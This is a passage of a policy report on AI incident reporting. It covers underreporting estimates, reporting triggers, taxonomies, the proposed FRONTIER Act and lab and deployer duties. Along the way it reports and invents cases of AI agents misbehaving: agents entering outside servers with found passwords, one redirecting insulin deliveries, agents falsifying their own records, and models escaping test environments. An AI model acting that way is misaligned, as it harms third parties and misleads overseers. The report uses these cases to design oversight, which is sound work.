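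Failures that happen in public are also more likely to enter the collections. Another 19 of the 148 entries concern errors in legal filings, policy documents, journalism and similar records, many of them invented quotations or court cases. Judges and opposing lawyers check citations, and courts publish their decisions when they punish lawyers. If an AI system invents a source in a company's internal memo, there is no court decision for a journalist to find. Only five entries concern jobs, prices or profiling, although companies use AI for all three.

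### Failures that the victims can't see

Small errors spread over many people are hard to notice. In a 2020 study that Allmendinger and colleagues include among their incidents, researchers tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A user would have seen only their own errors, and might have blamed a bad microphone, so the pattern appeared only when somebody compared many speakers.

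People may also be unable to tell when an AI system has made a wrong decision about them. A rejected job applicant usually gets the same short email whether the software judged them fairly or misread their CV. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI scored applicants without their knowledge, which would have made it hard for them to complain about a wrong score.

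Missing warnings are just as hard to recognise, because someone who receives no warning can't tell that the system should have sent one. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The database didn't add this incident until mid-2026.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that labs and deployers may be unable to detect harms with such diffuse effects, and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected. But the rejected applicant doesn't know that anything went wrong, and so can't report it.

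### Failures inside companies

Companies' internal records contain many failures that never reach the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI, though Microsoft withheld the exact number. These were mostly service faults rather than harms to people. Of the severe incidents it studied in depth, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid output.

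People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. One reason is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service. A monitor can easily measure whether a model responds within two seconds, but measuring whether the response is right is much harder, and users often had to report bad output themselves. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since.

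Microsoft supplied the data and employed most of the researchers, including the two lead authors, who were interns. The findings are not flattering to the company, which makes them more credible. But the records leave out failures that neither people nor monitors noticed.

Companies rarely report individual AI failures in their SEC filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). Many of the incidents may not have been material, and companies may have announced others elsewhere, so the low rate doesn't prove concealment. Companies had told investors about the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents with AI they supplied, but before only 24% of incidents with AI they merely used.

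A survey can reveal failures that appear in neither filings nor newspapers. SHL, which sells recruitment tests to employers, published a survey of workers who had lost their jobs to AI. According to the OECD's monitor, employers later asked 19.1% of these US workers to return because the AI had not performed as expected. The monitor lists the survey as one incident, although it must cover failures at many companies.

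The SHL figure still isn't a rate of unreported incidents, since an AI system can disappoint an employer without harming anyone or breaking a limit. A survey asking managers about failures they kept private would come closer to measuring that rate. But managers can describe only the failures they know about, and may not admit the worst ones even anonymously. Who pays for the survey also matters, because a company that sells AI monitoring benefits from a high number.

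### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 40%. If its 200 incidents are also 40% of all incidents, the total is 500. The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so 210 would be missing from both.

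This works only if being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same newspapers break this condition. Suppose 5,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 500 of them. Two editors choosing independently from those 500 could easily produce the same lists of 200 and 150, with 60 in common. The formula would again give 500, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered. The other 4,500 could not appear on either list, and no one could tell from the lists that they existed.

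The editors' choices can distort the estimate further. If both prefer dramatic stories, the overlap might rise to 100 and the estimate would drop to 300. If one searches where the other hasn't, as Atherton did in Kosovo, the overlap might fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 1,500. Comparing the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker would be pointless because every incident in the tracker is also in the database, so the estimate would always equal the number of incidents already in the database.

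An experiment with AI agents shows that estimates from dependent lists can be badly wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions, so the true number of actions was known. Theodoro cut off both of the logs recording the actions at the same time, for 15 to 45 seconds. The range estimated from these two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

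Theodoro then added a record, independent of the logs, of the agents' changes that remained at the end of each run. With this record, the range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro, who works on a commercial AI product, tested only one setup and excluded 23 other runs because of technical problems. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the result to 269 of 300, which is still a large improvement.

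No comparably independent record exists for most AI incidents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities. They warn that the number of undisclosed events can't be estimated from the duplicates, because the sources overlap and are not a random sample. Percentages within the registry also depend heavily on which sources are included. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, but without the ten largest sources the figure would be 40%.

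### Audits and independent logs

An audit checks the AI system's work directly instead of relying on reports. Suppose a bank's AI assistant answers 200,000 customer questions a year, and an auditor finds 12 seriously wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000. This suggests about 2,400 such answers a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1,400 to 4,200. If the bank's staff logged 60 that year, they recorded about 2.5% of the estimated total. The US auditors who read hospital charts used the same approach.

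Audits are poor at finding rare failures. If the assistant gives dangerous advice to one customer in 100,000, it will do so about twice a year, and a sample of 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including either case. The auditor must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. It is easy to check whether an interest rate was misquoted, but hard to tell whether a job applicant was wrongly rejected, because nobody will ever see how well that person would have done the job.

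Independent logs are better for rare but conspicuous events. The FBI's access to Hive's control panel provided one for ransomware. For an AI agent, the log could come from the system it acts on, such as a bank's payment records, which will show a transfer even if the agent's own records don't. An independent source matters because METR found small falsifications in some of the records left by OpenAI's agents.

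But the payment records won't show why the agent made the transfer. An investigator also needs the agent's instructions, its reasoning and the web pages it read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases usually lack such sensitive details.

### Why there is no single rate

The 9,001 incidents in the merged databases are best read as a rough minimum for the harm that became public. The total number of AI failures is probably far higher, given how many collisions the press-based list left out and how many faults Microsoft recorded internally. But neither comparison gives a ratio for estimating that total, because California's figures include minor collisions and most of Microsoft's faults did not cause harm.

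The rates from medicine and ransomware can't be used to estimate how many AI failures go unreported. Researchers could check drug reactions against medical records, and Hive's victims knew they had been attacked. AI failures range from more obvious than a drug reaction to practically invisible.

Any overall rate of unreported failures would also depend on which failures it included. Suppose robotaxis have 100 crashes, of which their operators report 90, and hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants, of whom 10 find out and complain. About 99% of these failures go unreported, but if the definition leaves out wrongful rejections, the figure drops to 10%.

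## Which AI failures should be reportable, and how should they be sorted?

The share of AI failures that goes unreported depends on which failures people count, and a mandatory reporting law also has to define which ones count. The law's trigger determines which events reach the authority, and its taxonomy affects what the authority can learn from them. Two invented cases show why both matter.

In one case, software that ranks job applicants treats career breaks as missing qualifications. Over eight months it wrongly rejects 4,000 people who applied to 40 employers, and nobody notices until an auditor compares the scores with the CVs. In the other, a lab's AI agent finds a password online during an internal test and uses it to enter another firm's server. It lists the files and leaves without copying or damaging anything.

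### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could argue its way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Deaths, financial losses, unlawful rejections | Thefts and escapes that have hurt nobody yet | "Something else caused the harm" |
| Limit broken | Unauthorised access, stolen model weights, disabled monitoring | Harm from a system that stays within its limits | "That wasn't a limit" |
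| Near miss | Failures that luck or a safeguard stopped in time | Close calls that nobody recognised | "It could never have caused harm" |
| Surprising capability or behaviour | New dangers before they cause harm | Known dangers that continue | "We expected it" |

A harm trigger should cover the hiring tool, since 4,000 people unfairly lost a chance at a job. But the vendor could argue that most of them would have failed the interview anyway. If one in 20 would have been hired, the tool kept 200 people from getting a job, yet no applicant could show that they were one of the 200. A company may also be unable to see the harm. Gomez and colleagues describe a lab that observes its model helping someone with a weapon, or discovers that the model's weights have leaked, but cannot find out what happens next.

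A trigger based on limits covers the lab agent as soon as it logs in, and the server's records can prove it. The hiring tool breaks no limit unless someone has set a maximum error rate. If only a company's own rules count as limits, a company with fewer rules will have less to report. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting some limits themselves, such as a ban on entering outsiders' systems without permission.

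The agent's login may also be a near miss, because the agent might have deleted something. The lab could reply that the password gave the agent read-only access. Such disputes are hard to settle because they concern something that didn't happen.

A surprise trigger depends on what the lab expected. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that labs write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. If a lab stated in this document what the model could not do, it would find it hard to claim later that it had expected the opposite, but it could still make that claim if its predictions were vague.

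A general reporting duty needs at least two triggers, harm and limits, because harm alone would miss the agent and limits alone would miss the hiring tool.

### Should near misses be reportable?

Today's AI laws mostly make a failure reportable only if it causes harm. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) want a much wider duty to report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, called for a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, then proposed that mandatory reporting cover incidents and near misses, but not hazards, which companies could report voluntarily. Mitchell (2025), in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*, describes a later CSET report that also urged mandatory reporting.

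They argue that near misses differ from incidents only in outcome, so they can reveal new risks early and show what prevented the harm. In their example, a self-driving car runs a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. The fault needs the same repair whether or not the car hits anyone.

The main objection is that too many reports could overwhelm the system. Dixon and Frase exclude general risks from the reporting duty for this reason, but their definition of a near miss could cause the same problem. It includes any event in which something intercepted the harm, and AI companies' automatic filters constantly intercept harms. If a chatbot answers 100 million messages a day and a filter blocks one dangerous answer in 10,000, a literal reading of the definition would require 10,000 reports a day.

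An authority can avoid most of this by sorting events into tiers and accepting summaries for the lower ones. Suppose that in one month a lab has 10,000 minor events from 25 causes, and three cases in which an agent entered an outside system. It could report the three cases immediately and the minor events in a monthly table, with one line for each cause. If the count for one cause jumped from 40 to 900, the authority could ask for details.

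Labs could use summaries to hide failures, though, by putting a serious event in the monthly table or dividing one cause into five so that none looks large. The authority would therefore need the power to inspect a sample of the underlying records.

The case for mandatory near-miss reporting is strongest when the event also broke a limit, because logs can show whether a company concealed it. When a near miss depends on someone's opinion of what might have happened, a reporting duty is hard to enforce and may produce defensive reporting. Voluntary reporting with strong protections, as in aviation, seems more suitable for such cases.

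### Criteria for escalating an incident

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through them in order and either escalates the incident, alerts other countries or discards it.

The assessor checks whether AI contributed to the event and whether the event is within scope. Three kinds of event then lead to escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. This copies the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that such early triggers are justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences.

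For other events, the assessor groups incidents with a common cause and rates the harm on a five-level scale. Harm at level 4 or above leads to escalation if containing it requires international cooperation. The remaining criteria concern irreversible harm across borders and near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

The lab agent's break-in would be escalated immediately if it counted as a loss of control. The lab could argue that it was able to stop the agent at any time, in which case the near-miss criterion would probably lead to an alert. The assessor would group the hiring tool's 4,000 rejections together, but might still discard the case if all 40 employers were in one country. That is reasonable for an international system, but a national authority would need a lower threshold.

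Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. One of the five involved the model Grok, whose users, at the peak, created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, while the whole pattern rated 4 or 5. Yet they also note that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's quantified descriptions, which are a poor fit for harms such as lost dignity. The escalation therefore seems to have relied on judgement, and another assessor might have stopped at level 3. The designers ran the test themselves, so it can't show how consistently officials would apply the criteria.

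Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for problems such as psychosis or mania. If labs had to report whenever such cases existed, they would always be reporting. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance instead, as financial firms do for fraud losses. For example, a lab might have to report if the share rose from 0.07% to 0.1%.

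But a lab whose share stayed at 0.07% would never have to report, even if half a million people remained at risk. Abraham and colleagues would address this by asking experts to place each type of incident in one of six phases. One phase, "endemic and unmitigated", is for incidents whose rate is stable but high and where controls have not meaningfully reduced the harm, so a stable rate could still lead to action. The experts would use statistical models, which the researchers found inadequate on their own.

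### What happened, why, and who was harmed

Once a report arrives, the authority has to sort it. The main schemes record different things, and they disagree about both invented cases:

| Scheme | What it records | Hiring tool | Lab agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | 29 criteria, including severity and type of harm | Incident; harm to rights, perhaps also economic | Probably a hazard |
| CSET harm framework | Tangible or intangible harm, actual or potential | Tangible if someone can show lost income | Potential harm only |
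| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains of risk, with 24 subdomains | Discrimination, or a system failure | A system failure, or a security problem |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, whether intentionally, and when | AI; unintentional; after deployment | AI; intention disputed; before deployment |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause | Ranking applicants; a classifier; perhaps biased data | Passing a test; a language model; cause unknown |
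| Agent Incident Registry | The agent's role, how the event came to light, and the outcome | Excluded, unless the tool uses generative AI | Agent acted without an attacker; perhaps actual harm |

The most important disagreement is over whether the agent did harm. Under the OECD's definitions, entering a server without damaging anything is probably a hazard. But Kumar and colleagues, who built the registry, counted a research demonstration as actual harm because code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. By that standard, entering the server was enough to harm its owner. One database could therefore record harm and another none, even if both recorded the facts correctly.

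The MIT causal taxonomy has a different problem with the agent's break-in, which is hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. Nobody at the lab intended it, but the agent used the password to reach a goal. The answer depends on whether the person classifying it thinks software can have intentions, so an authority would do better to record what the agent was trying to achieve.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a form has separate fields for what happened, why, and who was harmed. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, since the student was not physically injured, and the cause as poor reliability. The paper allowed only one main cause per incident, so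 its counts leave out the lack of a human check before the police response, which was probably easier to fix than the detector.

A form should also not assume that the victims used the system. The rejected applicants never used the hiring tool, and the server's owner never used the agent. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's form covers groups such as workers and children.

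The schemes also differ in how much information they collect. The OECD's has 29 criteria, which Perset and colleagues chose from 88 candidates, while the version of CSET's framework in the AI Incident Database has 70 fields and GMF has 18. The seven mandatory OECD fields are the title, a description, AI's role in the event, the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The AI system's name and version are optional, which makes sense for a form open to the public. But a company should have to give them, because an authority can't connect failures of the same model without them.

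Agents require more detail. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They recommend recording:

- the agent's messages, reasoning and changes to its memory
- the tools it could use and those it did use
- how much autonomy it was meant to have and how much it had in practice
- who delegated the task, and whose permissions the agent used.

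Outsiders can rarely supply this information. In the Agent Incident Registry, the field for tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them don't show how any safeguards performed. The lab or deployer has to fill in these fields, and can do so only if it kept the logs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

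### Do different people sort the same incident alike?

Researchers test this by giving the same incidents to two people. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

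Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the cause, below the usual standard of 0.8 for firm conclusions. They agreed even less on whether to flag an incident for its plausible worst case, with a kappa of 0.58. Near-miss rules require much the same judgement, so even honest companies would probably apply them inconsistently.

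The coders often disagreed over whether a use was improper or malicious. News stories may not reveal what the user intended, and better definitions of the two terms can't provide that information.

People with better information can agree on causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 failures of AI services, which engineers sorted into four types of cause using a shared rulebook. A second round of labelling for 31 of the failures gave a kappa of 0.89. But four broad categories are easier to apply than dozens, so better information doesn't explain the whole difference.

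Clear questions also help people classify incidents consistently. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged from news stories which work tasks an incident involved, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.89. An authority should test agreement in this way before it adopts a taxonomy, and merge or redefine the categories that people apply inconsistently.

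A language model could apply the categories more cheaply. In the workplace study, a model's agreement with the researchers rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after they refined its instructions. But they measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents they had used to refine the instructions, so the model may do worse on new ones.

Even consistent categories don't show which failures matter most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incident records. Agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.20), and the range of uncertainty included zero, which would mean no agreement beyond chance. Prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that an AI system reads, came first in the experts' ranking and twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation came thirteenth in the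 experts' ranking and second in the data. The experts may be wrong, but false answers are also much easier to notice than hidden instructions. A list of reportable events based only on past incidents would tend to leave out failures that are hard to notice.

### Counting one flaw at hundreds of deployers

When many organisations use the same model, the number of incidents depends on what the authority counts. Suppose two models cause the following failures in a year:

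| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 1 | 30 |
| Deployers affected | 300 | 30 |
| People harmed | 6,000 | 600 |

Model B looks 30 times worse than model A if each flaw counts as one incident, but model A looks ten times worse if each affected deployer does. The number of flaws shows how many repairs the developer has to make, and the other two numbers show how far the damage spread. An authority should therefore keep one record for each flaw, link the deployers' reports to it and publish all three numbers.

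The Agent Incident Registry gives a campaign of attacks one record, regardless of the number of victims. Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to assume that equally weighted records represent equal numbers of affected people.

The unit also determines whether anyone has to report. If a rule required reports of wrongful decisions affecting at least 500 people, none of the 40 employers in the hiring case would reach the threshold, because they wrongly rejected an average of 100 applicants each. The vendor would reach it with 4,000, but could report the rejections only if it knew about them. Like the Basel rule for banks' losses, an AI rule should add up failures with a common cause, and it should make someone responsible for looking for them across deployers.

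At first, nobody may know whether similar reports have the same cause. If three hundred deployers report similar wrong answers, the model may be flawed, or many of them may have copied the same bad instructions from a website. The authority can link the reports provisionally and separate them if an investigation finds different causes. If a flaw returns after the developer's fix, a new record linked to the old one would show that the fix failed.

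### Changing the categories without losing the past

Any taxonomy will need changes as AI develops. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based taxonomy designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other". Even the new Agent Incident Registry lists the way the failure began as "other" in 113 of 487 records (23%). When the "other" category grows, the scheme probably needs revision. Categories based on harm should last longer, since people will still lose money or get hurt whatever the technology.

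Revising the categories can make trends meaningless. Suppose an authority recorded 4,000 "software faults" last year. This year it adds a category for agents that exceed their permissions and records 900 of them. Such cases would seem to have risen from zero to 900, though last year's may have been counted as software faults.

The authority could check by recoding a random sample of 100 of last year's software faults. If 15 belong in the new category, last year's total for that category was about 600, with a plausible range of roughly 370 to 930. The number may therefore have risen by half or not at all. A larger sample would narrow the range.

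This works only if the old reports are detailed enough to recode. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon recommend collecting both structured and unstructured data. Fixed categories are easier to count, while a written account can reveal a problem that no category covers.

Written accounts can also expose secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues would therefore generally leave them out of standardised reports and keep the categories broad enough that no single report stands out. An authority could still collect full accounts if it kept them confidential and published only the categories. It should also give every report a permanent number that doesn't depend on its category, as the Agent Incident Registry does, so that researchers can still find an incident after its classification changes.

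## What should labs and deployers have to report, and on what terms?

Once lawmakers have decided which AI failures must be reported, they have to decide who reports them, how quickly, to whom and with what protection. Most proposals so far concern labs. The proposals differ on how much a report should contain and whether the government should only learn from it or also punish the company that files it.

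### The main proposals

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Any company that has trained a model above the state laws' computing threshold would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the detailed rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

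The bill keeps the four categories of incident in the state laws, but a lab would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The maximum fine is $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a report filed 30 days late could in theory cost $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The bill would override the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

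The bill does not define "loss of control". According to the Canary commentary, the phrase covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, but a lab could argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the model at any time. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had already objected to the term "critical safety incident". It cited the US law on cyberattack reporting, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

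A report under the bill would need only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, unless the Under Secretary asked for more. Dixon and Frase propose a much more detailed template, which covers the type of harm, its causes, existing safeguards and seven measures of severity, including how long the harm lasted and whether it is reversible. They would also require companies to submit technical documentation of the model and its training data, and would create an independent agency to investigate major incidents.

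Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability in biology or hacking. They emphasize unreleased models, because labs use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Other proposals differ over the government's role. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* would involve a government agency in amending a lab's safety procedures after an incident. The Federation of American Scientists prefers a confidential hub, probably at the US standards agency NIST, to encourage companies to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would also give independent experts key information so they could advise labs and officials.

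Some lab leaders support a legal duty. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the same proposal, he asked for prompt reporting of safety incidents, according to Coin Insider. His support doesn't prove that a mandate would be cheap, since a large lab can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, Fischer and Presta report.

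### Who reports when a model fails in another company's product?

A deployer usually hears about a failure first, but only the lab can see whether its model has failed in the same way elsewhere. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would give the authority only what the lab knows, because it puts the reporting duty on developers and leaves any rules for deployers to the states.

Each company should report what it knows, even if some reports overlap. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed, which shows that a second report of the same event can be useful. AI companies would surely be less willing to report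 incidents than pilots are to report wildlife collisions, so the 91% figure doesn't carry over to AI.

A software vendor may also stand between the lab and the deployer. Wei and Heim expect more products to combine models from several labs, in which case the deployer may not know whose model failed. The law should therefore require vendors to tell their customers which model and version a product uses, and to pass reports to the lab within a day.

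The terms below are one way to divide the work. In the last column, "evidence" means data on AI failures, "analogy" means that another field uses a similar rule, and "judgement" means that the term has neither kind of support.

| Term | Labs | Deployers | Mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Serious harm, stolen weights, and models that enter outsiders' systems, disable monitoring or take over systems outside their test environment | Serious harm, and agents that break a limit in a way that affects customers or outsiders | Evidence from the 2026 break-ins |
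| First notice | 24 hours if someone can still prevent harm, otherwise 72 hours | The same, to the authority and the supplier | Analogy with cyberattack rules |
| Final report | 60 days after the company resolves the incident | The same, with technical details from the lab | Analogy with the EU's code for labs |
| Minor events | A table every three months, with one line per cause | None | Judgement |
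| Logs | Agents' actions for a year, full text for 90 days | The same, unless the supplier keeps them | Evidence that 30 days is too short; judgement on the rest |
| Small firms | No exemption for companies that train frontier models | Below 50 staff, only deaths and serious injuries, except in high-risk uses | Judgement |
| Checks | A yearly audit | Spot checks after complaints | Analogy with hospital audits |

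The lab's duty to report has to cover unreleased models and internal tests, because an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. But labs must also be free to run dangerous tests without reporting each one, so an agent that cheats inside its test environment would appear only in the quarterly table.

### One incident, reported by a deployer and a lab

Larkfield Pharmacies, an invented chain with 900 staff, uses an agent to order stock. The agent runs on a model from Orrin AI, an invented lab. On the morning of Tuesday 4 May 2027, a wholesaler called Penholt rings to ask why insulin meant for other pharmacies is going to Larkfield. By 11:00 Larkfield's staff have traced the changes to the agent. Patients may be without insulin, so the first notice is due within 24 hours. Larkfield sends it that afternoon:

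> **Larkfield Pharmacies, first notice, 4 May 2027, 16:30.** Between 1 and 4 May, our stock-ordering agent entered the systems of our wholesaler, Penholt, without permission, using a password from an old email. It redirected to us at least 12 insulin deliveries meant for other pharmacies. One patient of another pharmacy is in hospital. We don't know how many others have missed doses. We switched the agent off at 11:20, and Penholt changed the password at 11:45. Penholt is calling the other pharmacies, and we are sending them their insulin today. The agent runs on the 12 April version of Orrin 4.1. We told Orrin AI at 15:00. We don't know why the agent used the password or whether it entered other systems. We have saved its logs. Our contact is Dana Reyes, head of IT, who is available day and night.

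The notice doesn't include the cause, because nobody at Larkfield knows it yet. It also contains nothing an attacker could use, since Penholt has changed the password.

Orrin's own 24 hours start when Larkfield contacts it at 15:00. Orrin searches its logs for agents that have used passwords they came across, and finds them at six other customers. It warns all six on Wednesday morning and files its own notice. On 11 May it releases a corrected model, so the final report is due by 10 July:

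| Field | Larkfield's part | Orrin's part |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | First entry on 1 May, discovered on 4 May | First similar case on 19 April, at another customer |
| People harmed | 38 patients missed doses and one was in hospital for two nights; none was a Larkfield customer | No known injuries at the other six customers |
| What the agent could do | Read staff email and place orders without approval | Use any password it could read, by default |
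| Instructions and cause | Staff had told it to avoid shortages "whatever it takes" | The 12 April update had rewarded finished tasks more strongly |
| Safeguards that failed | The spending limit did not cover changes to other companies' orders | A monitor flagged two of the seven cases, but nobody reviewed them |
| Earlier warnings | None | A tester had described similar behaviour in March |
| Repairs | The agent can't read email, and a person approves changes | The new version misused a password in 3 of 500 tests |
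| Still unknown | Whether the agent read other confidential emails | Why 3 of the 500 tests still failed |
| Logs | Location, and the date of deletion | The same |

Most of these fields come from existing proposals. Dixon and Frase would record the safeguards and whether the people harmed were users of the system. Arnold and Llerena would ask how the lab detected the incident, whether it had seen similar ones before and what remains uncertain. Orrin's logs alone would have shown seven agents completing their tasks. The harm came to light only when a wholesaler phoned, and the lab had to search for the other customers.

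### What should companies keep, and for how long?

A final report can't contain everything an investigator might need, and it would be dangerous if it did. Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report by default from what it should keep and provide on request:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts, with personal details removed | All inputs and outputs, including the model's reasoning |
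| The system | Exact version, settings and links to public documentation | Training methods and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | What each tool was and what the agent could do with it | What the agent did with it, how it got access and any errors |

The log of changes would let Orrin link the behaviour to its 12 April update. In serious cases, Ezell and colleagues also propose letting investigators rerun the same version of the model to see whether it repeats the failure.

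Many companies delete the necessary records too soon. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Those limits apply to customers' data, but a similar 30-day limit on records of a lab's own agents would have been too short for the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find. Even the EU's six-month minimum would be too short for software that wrongly rejected job applicants for eight months before anyone noticed.

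Agent logs are cheap to store. If a company's agents perform 10,000 tasks a day and each task leaves a 2-megabyte log, a year's logs take up 7,300 gigabytes, which costs about $150 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Privacy is a better reason to delete logs, since they can contain medical questions and customers' names. A company could therefore keep the full text for 90 days, and for a year keep only a record of which tools the agent used, when, and with whose permission. It would save the full text of anything a monitor or a person had flagged.

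Some customers also have contracts under which the lab stores nothing. These contracts protect confidential work, but they may leave the lab with no evidence after an incident. The law should allow them only if the customer keeps the logs.

### Who should receive the reports, and should they be able to punish?

Some evidence supports sending reports to a body that can punish. Some US states make companies report data breaches to the attorney general. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that this reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly by making companies more careful. But fear of lawsuits suppresses reports. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms worried about litigation keep fewer records of cyberattacks.

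Both findings come from other fields, and they suggest separating enforcement from the analysis of causes. A regulator would receive the mandatory reports and could fine a company for hiding an incident, reporting it late or neglecting its monitoring. It could not use the company's own analysis of the causes as evidence in a penalty case, though it could prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. Companies would have less reason to let lawyers write that analysis.

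A separate investigator would examine the worst incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, can't punish anyone, and it lets companies take part in its inquiries. Wei and Heim think taking part encourages companies to cooperate because it gives them access to the findings. An AI investigator would also need the power to demand documents. The Canary commentary points out that the FRONTIER Act grants no such power, and that the US has already tried a weak version of such an investigator for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board, created in 2022, produced a thorough investigation of a break-in at Microsoft. But it had no subpoena power and no basis in statute, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during another investigation.

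It is less clear that AI needs an equivalent of NASA's confidential system for pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups of workers, some in partnership with unions, which barely exist at AI companies. Lab employees may therefore depend more on whistleblower protection. According to the Canary commentary, an earlier draft of the federal legislation included such protection, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

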